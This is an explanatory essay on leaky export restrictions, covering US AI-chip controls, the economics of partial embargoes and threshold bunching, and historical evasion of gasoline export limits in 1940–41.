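# Leaky export restrictions and the evasion of their thresholds

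## What export restrictions do and how goods get around them

An export restriction bans the sale of a good abroad or requires a government licence for it. Governments have restricted exports of oil, rare earths (a family of metals used in magnets and electronics), computers and, since 2022, the chips companies use to build artificial intelligence. The government usually sets a threshold for a measure such as speed, purity or quantity and requires a licence for anything above it.

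Some of a restricted good, or a substitute for it, often reaches the country the government wanted to keep it from. This is called leakage, whether or not anyone breaks the law. The damage depends on how much leaks and on what the government wanted the restriction to achieve. People who disagree about whether a restriction works may have different purposes in mind.

### Governments, lists and licences

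Export restrictions are national laws, though groups of states coordinate them. The Wassenaar Arrangement is the main such group for conventional arms and dual-use goods (those with both civil and military uses). According to the World Trade Organization (WTO), its 42 member states agree on lists of items by consensus, and each state then applies the lists through its own controls. This is a political commitment that does not legally bind the members.

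In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules for dual-use goods. BIS says in its regulations that these rules are effective partly because other states keep the same controls. The chip rules it issued in October 2022 departed from that practice. Mondaq's legal analysis *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production* describes them as unilateral, aimed only at China, and covering goods that were essentially commercial.

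A licence is official permission for a particular export. Only a relatively small percentage of exports require a licence application, according to BIS's *License requirements and exceptions*. When a company applies, BIS officials consider the item, its intended use, the reliability of each party to the sale and any intelligence they hold.

A presumption of denial is a standing policy of refusing applications unless the applicant gives officials a reason for an exception. Under a presumption of approval, officials start out in favor of granting the application, and under case-by-case review they start with no presumption either way. A presumption of denial is milder than a ban on paper, but the practical difference is small. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, expected officials to refuse most applications of this kind under the chip rules, and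 many companies do not bother to apply. BIS took this into account in January 2026, when it moved certain chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It forecast in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official gazette, that the change alone would bring 100 additional applications a year.

### Item, destination, end user and end use

According to BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* (Export Administration Regulations), whether an American exporter needs a licence depends largely on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. A different kind of control applies to each of these facts.

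Export controls depend on both the item and its destination. Exporters look for the entry that fits their product in the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of technical descriptions. A chart shows which reasons for control apply to each country, so the same machine may need a licence for one country but not for another.

End-user controls restrict who can receive a good. BIS can forbid sales to a named company, and in October 2023 it also began requiring a licence to sell controlled chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the buying office was. CSET described this as the first time BIS had used a buyer's headquarters to prevent circumvention. It expected officials to refuse a licence to send Nvidia's H100 AI chip to a Saudi subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, but to approve one for a Saudi subsidiary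 of the French company OVHcloud. The retreat from a later rule left some doubt about whether the licence requirement still applied, but BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

End-use controls depend on the intended use of the goods. For certain goods bound for China, Russia or Venezuela, BIS (2020) set a presumption of approval for civil users with civil purposes, and a presumption of denial for exports that would make a material military contribution. End-use controls can also cover goods that are not on any control list. In the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Best Practice Documents* (2018), member states undertake to require authorisation for unlisted dual-use goods going to a country under an arms embargo if the authorities have told the exporter that the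 goods may be for military use.

An exporter can identify the item from a data sheet and the destination from the shipping papers. The end user and the end use are much harder to establish, because they concern what happens after delivery and the buyer supplies most of the information.

### AI chips

An AI data-centre chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple calculations at the same time. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to handle 3D images in video games. AI developers use these chips to train models, which means adjusting the billions of numbers inside a model until its output improves. They also use them to answer requests with the trained model, which is called inference. Both tasks consist mostly of arithmetic, so a developer's supply of computing power limits how large a model it can train, how many experiments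 it can try and how many people it can serve.

A server is a computer that holds several of these chips, often eight, together with ordinary processors and memory. Large models need far more chips than one server holds, so engineers divide the work among thousands. The chips must continually exchange partial results over links called the interconnect, and if these links are slow, the chips sit idle waiting for data. A chip's usefulness for training therefore depends on both its own speed and the speed of its links.

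Chips also pass through several companies before they are used. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia sells to computer makers, which combine the chips with other companies' parts and sell the finished machines to data centres or cloud providers. He called the supply chain "very complicated" and acknowledged that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*.

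The United States justifies restricting such an ordinary commercial product by pointing to its military uses. In *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), BIS cited military planning and logistics, radar, signals intelligence and jamming, as well as facial recognition used for human rights abuses.

### Why the rules use thresholds

A government worried about military AI would ideally restrict chips for military AI, but customs officers cannot tell by inspecting a chip whether it is meant for that use. Officials and exporters need a test that gives everyone the same answer, so the Wassenaar members' criteria for listing an item include "the ability to make a clear and objective specification". In *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, Evans (2009) identified the same requirement as one of three assumptions behind all cooperation on technology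 controls: that governments know whom to target, can control the transfer, and can define the technology.

Numerical thresholds meet a practical need. American exporters may classify their own products without asking BIS, and an honest mistake does not excuse them from needing a licence. With a numerical threshold, a sales office can classify a product in an afternoon from its data sheet. Looser criteria take more effort to apply. The 2023 chip rule, for instance, also depends on whether a company "designed or marketed" a chip for data centres, and CSET noted that lawyers would have to study connector sockets and press releases to decide. Even a purely numerical test can be hard to apply at some points in the supply chain. Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, lack the technology to check an incoming design file against the thresholds, so they rely mainly on what the customer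 tells them.

A clear numerical threshold makes it easy for companies to sell products that fall just below it. Because usefulness rises gradually with performance, a product slightly under the threshold does almost the same work as one slightly over it, but needs no licence.

### Routes around a restriction

Stockpiling means buying ahead of an expected or announced restriction. A factory that expects a ban in the spring may order three years' supply of a part the winter before. After the October 2023 rule, CSET expected Chinese companies to fall back on weaker chips and on stockpiles of chips they had already imported.

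Manufacturers can design products that fall below a restriction's threshold, which leaves the buyer with a slightly different good. The trade news service Export Compliance Daily reported that Nvidia developed two chips, the A800 and the H800, to comply with the American rule of October 2022. A year later, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its criteria to restrict both.

Goods can be resold through a third country to which the exporter may ship. For example, a distributor there might order a server for a local customer and then send it to a forbidden one. Re-export means shipping a good onward from the country that first imported it, and it is often legitimate. Diversion means sending a good sold to a permitted buyer on to a forbidden one. American rules cover American products already abroad, foreign products with more than a set share of controlled American content, and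 some foreign products made with American technology.

Aggregation means combining goods or purchases that each fall under a threshold into a total that matches what the government restricts. The chip rules count all the chips on one circuit board together, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the threshold by mounting several weak chips side by side, but a buyer could still fill a building with separate weak ones. BIS revised its threshold in 2023 partly to stop customers buying many smaller chips "which, if combined, would be equally powerful as restricted chips" (quoted in Rhodium Group's *All In*, 2023). Whether the combined chips would in fact be as powerful is an engineering question.

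Remote access lets a company use chips without having them delivered, by renting time on them in somebody else's data centre and working over a network. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, gave The Straits Times the example of chips that sit in Johor, Malaysia, "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". Companies did this openly and on a large scale. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said on the ChinaTalk podcast's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025 that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer at Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. In November 2026, BIS introduced a licence requirement aimed at such rentals.

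Some of these routes are legal avoidance, which keeps within the letter of a rule, while others are evasion, which breaks it. Buying before a ban takes effect is avoidance, and so is selling a chip whose true performance falls under the threshold. Diverting goods to a forbidden buyer without the necessary licence is evasion, even if the first sale was lawful. American law holds a company liable if it knew of a violation, and CSET notes that this includes knowing that one is likely to occur. The boundary between avoidance and evasion can be uncertain, as it is for remote access. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes Chinese companies as having been able to rent restricted chips abroad before the November 2026 rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS, in issuing that rule, made "contestable" assertions about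 the legal status of earlier arrangements.

There is less evidence on evasion than on legal avoidance, because companies that avoid a rule can advertise their products and report the revenue, while smugglers hide both. The evidence on evasion also comes disproportionately from smugglers who got caught.

### What a restriction may be for

The simplest aim of an export restriction is to deny the target a good entirely, or to keep it from getting enough for a particular use. Controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons have this aim, and for some components even one successful shipment is too many.

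A government may settle for delay because it expects the target to get the technology eventually. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a law firm's account of the American rules of December 2024, describes them as "aimed at delaying" China's development of advanced AI. A government may also aim to raise the target's costs. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, spoke in September 2022 of export controls as a means to "impose costs on adversaries". But the target can sometimes absorb these costs. Wu observed that Chinese companies make up for weaker domestic chips by using more of them, which they can afford because electricity in China is cheap and the state subsidises the chips.

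A country's lead depends on what it has as well as on what its target gets. *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, treats Sullivan's speech as a major change in strategy. Washington had previously tried to block exports with military uses and to protect an existing advantage, but Sullivan wanted "as large of a lead as possible". A government that wants a large lead can still allow exports. When BIS opened the way to licences for Nvidia's H200 chip in January 2026, it cited the need to maintain American technological superiority and required exporters to certify that sales to China would not delay orders from American customers.

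Finally, a restriction may be a signal or a bargaining chip. *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) cites a rule on affiliates that BIS announced in September 2025 and suspended one month later, after trade talks between President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. The rule's value in the talks depended little on how many goods had gotten around it.

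A leak can defeat some of these aims without defeating others. Suppose a country wants 100,000 restricted chips but gets only 10,000, through smugglers. If the exporting government wanted to prevent weapons simulations that need 1,000 chips, it has failed. If it wanted to prevent a training run that needs 50,000, it has succeeded. Either way, suppose the restrictions have delayed the chips by a year and doubled their price. If companies in the exporting country hold 300,000 such chips, they have thirty times as many as the buyer, instead of the three times they would have had under free trade. The restrictions keep their value as a signal if prosecutors pursue the smugglers, but lose some of it if officials ignore them.

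Suppose the country instead rents the same 10,000 chips abroad, immediately and at the market price. It can still run the weapons simulations, with no delay or extra cost for those chips. But the provider keeps the chips, and a government with authority over the provider can have the service cut off. A stockpile, by contrast, postpones the effect of a restriction until the stock runs out or newer products make it outdated.

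The aims can also conflict. In November 2026, Trump suggested that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have held back restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). Megaspeed is a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

### The US chip rules in outline

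Morrison Foerster sees a long-term trend towards wider controls on chips, which BIS has followed "in fits and starts". The main steps, including one loosening, were these:

- October 2022: BIS requires licences to export advanced AI chips, and equipment for making advanced chips, to China.
- October 2023: BIS redraws the line to catch chips that Nvidia had designed beneath it, and extends the controls to more countries and to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.
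- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, which it announces in May that it will not enforce.
- April 2025: The US government tells Nvidia that it needs a licence to sell China the H20, a chip that the company had designed to fit beneath the 2023 line.
- January 2026: BIS replaces the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of the H200 and comparable chips to China.
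- November 2026: BIS requires licences for chips going to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and for advanced chips going to five more countries.

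## What economic theory says about a partial embargo

An embargo rarely keeps a good out of the target country completely, so economists usually treat a leaky embargo as a price increase. Buyers there can still get the good through smugglers or third countries, but they pay more for it and so buy less. How much a leak weakens the embargo depends on how much more they pay and how strongly they respond to the higher price.

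### The price premium

The premium is the extra amount a buyer in the target country pays, as a percentage of the ordinary price. The price elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity *e* is the same at every price, a premium *m* reduces purchases to (1 + *m*)^(−*e*) of their former level. With an elasticity of 1, a 50% premium cuts purchases by a third and a 100% premium cuts them by half. With an elasticity of 0.5, the cuts are about 18% and 29%. The table gives the cuts for a wider range of values.

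| Premium | Elasticity 0.1 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 18% | 33% | 56% |
| 100% | 7% | 29% | 50% | 75% |
| 200% | 10% | 42% | 67% | 89% |

These elasticities are assumptions, and the results depend heavily on them. Even for oil, which economists have studied for decades, estimates vary widely. *A Theory of Price Caps on Non-Renewable Resources* (Johnson, Rachel and Wolfram, 2023) cites a survey that puts the elasticity at 0.07 to 0.14 within about a year and at 0.26 to 0.82 after more than a decade. At those elasticities, a doubling of the price would cut oil purchases by 5% to 9% in the first year and by 16% to 43% in the long run. Buyers need time to change their equipment and habits, so the same premium reduces purchases more the longer it lasts.

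The premium has to cover the cost of seized goods. If officials seize one shipment in four, a smuggler must recover the cost of four shipments by selling three, which takes a premium of at least a third. Officials would have to catch half of all shipments to force a 100% premium through seizures alone. Bribes, false papers, detours and the risk of prison raise the premium further.

This reasoning assumes that smugglers can always bring in more at the going price. If their routes have a fixed capacity, buyers bid up the price until demand falls to that capacity. If the routes carry half the former volume, the premium is 100% when the elasticity of demand is 1 and 300% when it is 0.5. A high premium alone therefore doesn't show whether few goods are getting through or buyers want them badly. Growing demand also raises the premium, which attracts more smugglers. Chatham House's *AI export controls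 are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes the difficulty of enforcing chip controls to the rapid growth in demand for AI.

### Who collects the premium

Suppose companies in the target country would buy 1,000 chips at $30,000 each under free trade, spending $30 million. An embargo with a 100% premium raises the price to $60,000. If the elasticity of demand is 1, they buy 500 chips and still spend $30 million, half of which goes to middlemen. If it is 0.5, they buy 707 chips and spend about $42 million, of which $21 million goes to middlemen. In the second case the embargo reduces the number of chips by only 29% and raises total spending by 41%. That might satisfy a government that wanted to raise the target's costs, but it would not satisfy one that wanted to deny it the chips.

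The money also pays for more smuggling. *The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006), which uses illegal drugs as its example, shows that the less demand or supply responds to price, the more it costs society to reduce the trade further through enforcement. When demand is inelastic, stricter enforcement reduces consumption but increases the resources that traffickers use up, according to a summary of the model from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school.

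CNAS (2025) estimated that the profits from three reported chip-smuggling cases in 2024 exceeded BIS's annual enforcement budget. *The Economics of Compute Export Controls*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats such profits as an argument against the controls, because the controls tax American chip designers and hand the profit to smugglers and intermediaries. But the smugglers' profit is still a cost to the target, so this argument is strongest when the government imposing the controls cares mainly about its own companies' income.

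### Substitution

Buyers who lose part of their supply can also switch to substitutes or use what they have more carefully. The American economist Mancur Olson made this the central point of *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963), which examines how Britain survived the Napoleonic Wars and two world wars without famine despite depending on imported food. Before the Second World War, Britain imported more than three quarters of its wheat and flour, fats, butter, cheese and sugar. By 1942 food imports had fallen to half the rate of the war's first nine months, yet calories eaten per person stayed about the same, as the economic historian Mark Harrison recounts in a VoxEU column.

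Olson argued that a rich country uses food in many ways, most of them not essential. In his view it is "the type of use that distinguishes a necessity from a luxury", so no good is essential in itself. When supply falls, people give up the least important uses first.

Olson explained a disappointment of the Allied bombing campaign in the same way. In 1943, American bombers largely destroyed the factories around Schweinfurt that made about half of Germany's ball bearings. Allied analysts expected this to cripple weapons production, but it had almost no visible effect. German manufacturers had been using ball bearings in many places where plain bearings would do. They switched to plain bearings there, kept the ball bearings for the few uses that required them, and rebuilt the lost capacity at scattered sites. Olson criticised the planning models of the time for assuming that every product needed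 its inputs in fixed proportions, which rules out such adjustments.

A partial embargo is a weak way to stop a small, important use of a widely used good. If a country uses its AI chips mostly for advertising and video recommendations, its government can respond to a shortage by moving some chips to military work. The burden of the embargo then falls on the companies that lose their chips.

Olson thought economic warfare could be useful, but he expected it to fail when the target was wealthy and the interruption partial. He gave German oil as a case where neither condition held for long. Germany had no oil reserves of its own and lost access to the Romanian fields in August 1944, while Allied bombers repeatedly hit its synthetic oil plants. By December, Germany's plans for the Ardennes offensive relied on capturing Allied fuel.

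Substitution also becomes more expensive as it goes on. Broadberry and Harrison (2025), in *Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work*, describe it as a series of rounds. In the first round the target uses up stocks, cuts the least important uses and finds the cheapest alternatives, so the embargo appears to have done nothing. Each later round starts with smaller reserves and costlier options. They think people who expect immediate results are too easily disillusioned, because the damage shows up slowly and in parts of the economy that the target's government is willing to sacrifice.

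### Third countries and the world market

Economists call a good fungible if any unit of it serves as well as any other. Crude oil is nearly fungible. Suppose countries A and C both export oil, and A stops selling to B. B can buy more from C, whose former customers then buy from A. Everyone ends up with about as much oil as before, but B pays for longer voyages and loses a little bargaining power.

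An embargo raises prices more when buyers cannot easily switch suppliers. *On the Design of Effective Sanctions* (Hausmann, Schetter and Yildirim, 2022) models a coalition that bans exports to a target country, assuming that each country makes its own variety of every product. In the model, the average price of a banned product in the target country rises by a factor of (1 − *S*)^(1/(1 − σ)), where *S* is the coalition's market share before the ban and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily buyers switch between varieties from different countries.

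With σ equal to 5, a coalition with half the market raises the average price by 19%, one with 90% by 78%, and one with 99% by 216%. Most of the effect comes from the last few suppliers to join. Hausmann and colleagues also estimate the loss to the target's economy, which depends on how important the product is and how easily companies can replace it with other inputs. With their figures for a hard-to-replace input, raising the coalition's share from 50% to 90% more than quadruples the loss.

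The formula assumes that none of the coalition's goods get through. If buyers can get them from middlemen at a 50% premium, the same mathematics shows that the average price rises by about 38% instead of 78% for a coalition with 90% of the market. At a 100% premium, it rises by 59%.

An embargo's effect rises steeply when the coalition holds a high share of the market, which gives outsiders a reason not to join. The fewer sellers remain, the more they can charge, whether they are countries outside the coalition or traders who buy from its members and resell. A government can counter this by penalizing third countries or by making access to its own market conditional on compliance, but the embargo then depends on how much those countries have to lose. AI chips should be easier to restrict than oil because few companies design the best ones, but resale can still create additional sellers.

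### The case for partial measures

Recent models give several reasons to restrict exports even when the restriction will leak. One is that the losses can be very unequal. Before 2022, the European Union supplied about 40% of Russia's imports, but Russia took less than 2% of the EU's exports. *On the design of effective sanctions* (Hausmann, Schetter and Yildirim, 2024) estimates that the export bans on Russia typically caused a welfare loss there about 100 times as large as in the countries imposing them. Better coordination and targeting could increase Russia's loss by another 80% or so with little extra loss to the coalition. At that ratio, a ban could lose much of its effect and still hurt the target far more than the sender.

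A mild restriction may even benefit the country that imposes it. When a large exporter sells a little less, scarcity raises the price that foreigners pay. This improves the exporter's terms of trade (the price of what it sells relative to what it buys) at the foreign buyers' expense. *A Theory of Economic Sanctions as Terms-of-Trade Manipulation*, by John Sturm (2022), who now publishes under the surname Becko, shows in a model of two trading countries that a weak sanction starting from free trade therefore harms the target and benefits the sender, as long as the target does not retaliate. Stronger sanctions have a cost for the sender too.

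The result also shows when a complete ban makes sense. In a simple version, the best export tax as a share of the foreign price is (1 + *w*)/ε, where ε is the elasticity of the target's demand for the sender's goods and *w* is the number of dollars the sender would give up to cost the target one dollar. If ε is 4, the best tax is 25% for a government that cares only about its own income and 50% for one that would give up a dollar to cost the target a dollar. A government should ban the export entirely only if it would give up at least three dollars to cost the target one, or at least one dollar if ε is 2.

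Leaks weaken the argument for a ban, because a buyer with other sources responds more strongly to the sender's price. Sturm makes this point about a country that imposes sanctions alone, whose target can trade with third countries instead. In his model, the sender collects the tax. If smugglers collect the premium instead, the target still pays, but the sender loses the gain that made a mild restriction attractive.

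Johnson and colleagues built a leak into their model, which deals with a restriction on what the target sells. In late 2022, the G7 countries and their allies forbade their companies to ship, insure or finance Russian seaborne oil sold above $60 a barrel. In the model, a perfectly enforced cap leads Russia to raise its output, whereas many analysts had feared that Russia would cut output and drive up the world price. A large producer normally holds back some oil to keep the price high, but under a binding cap it gets $60 a barrel however little it sells, so it has no reason to hold back. In an interview published by the American Economic Association, *The economics of sanctioning a petrostate* (2026), Wolfram compared the harm of such a cap to wiping out more than half of Russia's oil reserves.

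Leaks in a price cap restore the producer's incentive to withhold output. In a tight market, a producer that can sell a limited amount outside the cap at the world price may earn more by selling only that amount. In the model, a producer that can sell about a third of its normal output outside the cap avoids about two thirds of the harm. The best cap is therefore higher when leaks are larger. If the producer can sell a sixth of its output outside the cap, the best cap is $55 for a cautious government and $20 for a more aggressive one. With very large leaks, it is about $100 for both.

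Two of the three economists worked on the cap, Johnson as an informal adviser and Wolfram as a Treasury official. Their model also takes the size of the leak as given, although Russia enlarged it by buying tankers. They cite an estimate that Russia spent about $10 billion on the tankers and raised the share of its oil exports outside the cap from 20% in April 2022 to 67% in August 2024. A target that expects a restriction to last has good reason to invest in ways around it.

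### Products just beneath a threshold

The studies above treat a restricted good as a single product, but a government that sets a technical threshold restricts only part of a product range. Economists who study taxes have a well-developed theory of how people behave near such thresholds. Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, distinguishes kinks, where the slope of a person's budget constraint changes, from notches, where the constraint itself jumps.

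A tax system has a kink if a higher rate applies only to income above a certain line, and a notch if crossing the line raises the rate on all income. Suppose people who earn up to $50,000 pay 20% of their income, and people who earn more pay 25% of all their income. Someone who earns $50,000 keeps $40,000, while someone who earns $51,000 keeps only $38,250. Nobody has a financial reason to earn between $50,000 and about $53,300, so taxpayers cluster just below the line and leave a gap above it. Economists call the cluster bunching. They estimate how strongly people respond to the tax by comparing the size of the cluster with the number of taxpayers they would otherwise expect there. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2022) traces the method to a 2010 study of kinks by Emmanuel Saez, which Kleven and Mazhar Waseem extended to notches in 2013.

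A licence requirement is a very large notch. Suppose a chip sells for $300 per point of performance, and a government requires a licence for chips of 60 points or more and grants one application in ten. A company with a 100-point chip priced at $30,000 can expect $3,000 per chip from the restricted market. If it reduces the chip to 59 points, it can sell it there freely for $17,700. Ignoring the cost of the redesign, any chip between 60 and 590 points would earn more if it were reduced to 59. The gap above the threshold is therefore nearly tenfold, compared with about 7% in the tax example.

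Chip companies can also hit a target more exactly than taxpayers can. People don't fully control their incomes, so those incomes cluster loosely around a tax threshold, whereas an engineer can set a chip's speed to a chosen figure. Nvidia did this with the A800 and H800 in response to the 2022 rule.

A threshold can work even when products bunch just below it. In the example, the buyer gets 59 points per chip instead of 100, which is what the rule was meant to achieve. The threshold fails if the buyer can cheaply make up the difference by buying more chips, or if the company cuts only the quality that the rule measures and keeps those that matter more for the buyer's work. A government can lower the threshold, but products will then bunch below the new one, and the rule will cover more ordinary products that there was no reason to restrict.

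### Buying ahead of a restriction

A buyer who expects an embargo faces a price increase with a known or likely date. *Stockpiling Strategies and Cartel Prices*, a *Bell Journal of Economics* article on oil reserves, describes an embargo as "in effect an infinite import price". If the embargo is likely to leak, the expected price is finite, but the buyer's reasoning is the same. Buying a year early pays if the chance of the restriction, multiplied by the premium it would cause, exceeds the cost of holding the good for a year.

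Suppose an idle chip costs its owner 30% of its price a year, mostly because newer chips make it less valuable. If a buyer expects a 50% chance of an embargo that would double the price, buying a year early saves an expected 50% of the current price, more than the 30% holding cost. At a 25% chance, the expected saving is only 25%, so buying early loses money on average. Chips take up much less space than oil but, unlike oil, lose value in storage, which limits how many years' supply a buyer will stockpile. A company can avoid some of this loss by using the chips as soon as they arrive.

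Stocks also delay the effect of an embargo when the good is a machine that lasts for years. Hausmann and colleagues illustrate this by raising their price factor to the power of δ, the weight of new purchases in the service buyers get from all their machines. With a 90% coalition share and σ equal to 5, a complete ban raises the average price of new machines by 78%. If δ is 0.2, the cost of using machines rises by only 12% in the short run. Companies have been adding to their stocks of AI chips so quickly that δ is probably higher for chips than for aircraft or machine tools, and an embargo on chips should therefore take effect sooner.

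Buying ahead distorts before-and-after comparisons. Suppose a country normally buys 100 units a year, then buys 150 in the year before an embargo and 50 in the year after. Its purchases have fallen by two thirds, but over the two years it has bought the same 200 units it would have bought anyway. Broadberry and Harrison point out that a blockade can have effects before it begins, if a government expects it and prepares. Buyers may also put off purchases if they think a restriction will soon end, which makes the restriction look more effective than it would be if it were permanent.

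### Why smugglers favour the best goods

Shipping costs usually depend on size and weight and have little to do with quality. The economists Armen Alchian and William Allen pointed out in 1964 that such a fixed cost per unit makes high-quality goods cheaper relative to low-quality ones in distant markets. In the standard example, transport adds the same amount to the price of every apple, so the ratio of a good apple's price to a bad one's is lower far away than near the orchard.

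Smuggling may have the same effect. Suppose that outside the target country the best chip costs $30,000 and a weaker one $12,000, so the best chip costs as much as 2.5 weaker ones. If smuggling adds $15,000 to the price of each, they cost $45,000 and $27,000, and the best chip costs as much as 1.67 weaker ones. If the best chip does twice as much work, the weaker chip is the better buy under free trade, because it does the same work for $12,000 instead of $15,000. With smuggling, the same work costs $27,000 on weaker chips and $22,500 on the best one, so the embargo gives buyers a reason to prefer the chip that the government most wants to keep from them.

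A proportional mark-up removes the effect. If smugglers add 50% to every price, the chips cost $45,000 and $18,000, and the ratio is still 2.5. Combining a proportional mark-up with a fixed charge has an intermediate effect. If smugglers add 50% and then $15,000, the prices are $60,000 and $33,000, and the ratio is 1.82.

Trade data support the theory. Hummels and Skiba (2003), in *Shipping the Good Apples Out*, found that within narrowly defined product categories, exporters charged higher prices to destinations with higher shipping costs and lower prices where tariffs were higher. Tariffs are mostly proportional to price, so this is the pattern the theory predicts. *A Test of the Alchian-Allen Conjecture with Transaction-level Trade Data*, which uses customs records from Kosovo, reports the same pattern. But both studies cover legal trade, and smugglers have different costs. Concealment,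 false papers and extra freight cost about as much for a weak chip as for a strong one. The loss from a seized shipment is proportional to the price of the goods, and a middleman's fee may be too.

The effect also disappears if the weaker chip is legal. In the example, a chip just beneath the threshold would sell for $12,000 with no smuggling cost, while the best chip would cost $45,000, or 3.75 times as much. Buyers would get the same work much more cheaply from legal chips. The theory predicts that smugglers will carry the best restricted chips, and that demand for them will depend on how good the best unrestricted chip is.

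### Domestic production

A common objection to export restrictions is that they speed up the target's own production. Like a protective tariff, the premium on restricted goods creates a market for local producers who could not otherwise compete with imports, and who improve with practice. A government that has lost its supply once also has a stronger reason to subsidise local producers.

In *Human Action*, the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued against wartime self-sufficiency because a country that makes substitutes at higher cost uses up extra labour and materials, while its adversary can use its own for something else. Broadberry and Harrison add that Germany, Italy and Japan became more vulnerable in one respect when they reduced their imports in the 1930s. They eliminated the imports that were easy to replace, leaving mostly oil, ore and coal that they could not produce at any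 price, so losing one more shipment hurt them more than before.

Even if a restriction speeds up domestic production, this may not outweigh the delay it causes. Suppose that under free trade the target's industry would match foreign goods in ten years, and that a restriction shortens this to seven but reduces the target's supply by 30% in each of those seven years. The target loses about two years' worth of goods. In years eight to ten it makes at home what it would otherwise have imported, so it has no more goods than under free trade, but it benefits because nobody can cut off its supply during those three years.

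For the gain to outweigh the loss, the restriction must have caused the faster progress. If the target's government had already decided to become self-sufficient, its industry would have advanced anyway. The industry must also still be able to get the tools it needs, which is why the American rules cover equipment for making advanced chips as well as the chips. Finally, independence in those three years must be worth more than the lost supply. That could happen if the exporting country would have wanted to impose an embargo then, for example during a war, or if the target's industry went on to overtake its foreign competitors or take their customers in other countries.

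Some people prefer to sell now and save the embargo for a crisis, when a dependent target would have no replacement ready. But machines already sold keep working, so a late embargo on a good like AI chips would take effect slowly, and the target would already have had years of full supply. The choice depends on when the exporting government expects the goods to matter most.

### What theory cannot settle

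Working out how many goods an embargo has stopped requires the elasticity as well as the premium, and estimating the elasticity requires data on quantities, which smugglers hide. The available estimates of those quantities have wide ranges. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimates that computing power equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips was smuggled to China through 2025.

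Other questions need different evidence. Only smugglers' prices for several chip models would show whether smuggling costs are fixed per chip or proportional to its price, and so which chips smugglers prefer. Engineers have to test how well several weaker chips can replace a strong one. Judging whether a restriction sped up the target's industry requires estimating how that industry would have developed without it, which nobody can observe. Even an exact count of leaked goods would not show how the target used them.

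## Historical cases of evaded definitions: gasoline, computers and rare earths

Governments used technical definitions to restrict exports of ordinary commercial goods long before AI chips existed. The United States restricted gasoline in 1940 and, with its allies, computers in the 1990s, and China restricted rare earths around 2010. Buyers or exporters got around all three definitions, and officials, auditors and scholars recorded how.

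### Gasoline and scrap iron, 1940 to 1941

On 26 July 1940 Roosevelt (1940) proclaimed that exporting petroleum products, tetraethyl lead, or iron and steel scrap from the United States would require a licence from 1 August. Read literally, this covered all the American oil that Japan was buying in the fourth year of its war in China. The regulations that followed covered much less. The Pittsburgh Press (1940) reported that some cabinet members had persuaded the president to sign an oil embargo, and that the State Department then narrowed it to high-test gasoline and the scrap ban to the top grade, "No. 1 scrap". Herbert Feis, then an economic adviser in the State Department, gives much the same account in *The Road to Pearl Harbor* (1950).

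Octane number measures how far an engine can compress a fuel before the fuel ignites too early. Higher compression gives more power, so aircraft need higher octane than cars. Refiners raised the number by adding tetraethyl lead. The regulations set the threshold at 87 octane, measured after a standard dose of 3 cubic centimetres of the additive per gallon. Ordinary car fuel was about 65 octane.

Japanese buyers avoided the 87-octane threshold for aviation gasoline by ordering 86. Transcripts and memos in Treasury secretary Morgenthau's (1940) *Diary, Book 317* describe two such cargoes. The steamer *Minerva* left Houston around 30 August with 18,857 barrels for Japan, and tests showed that the standard dose of lead would bring the gasoline to 86 octane. A Treasury official noted that it was therefore not technically aviation gasoline, but that a little more lead would probably raise it to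 87 and the Japanese could perhaps use it as it was. A month later the *Panamanian* was at Galveston with about 50,000 drums of gasoline that averaged 86.4 octane. One person at Morgenthau's staff meeting had guessed 86 before the test, "because they are just trying to get in under the wire". Tax economists study the same kind of bunching just below a threshold. Customs officers also had little means of catching exporters who lied, because their only check on a cargo was the exporter's own declaration.

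By the spring of 1941, the State Department had licensed about 9.2 million barrels of gasoline for Japan since the restriction began, according to *The Export of Petroleum Products to Japan*, a memo Yost wrote as a licensing official there. That was more than twice what Japan normally imported from all sources in a year before the war. Most of it was good enough for aircraft or could be made so "by a very simple process", and many applicants stated openly that the Japanese army or navy wanted it for aviation.

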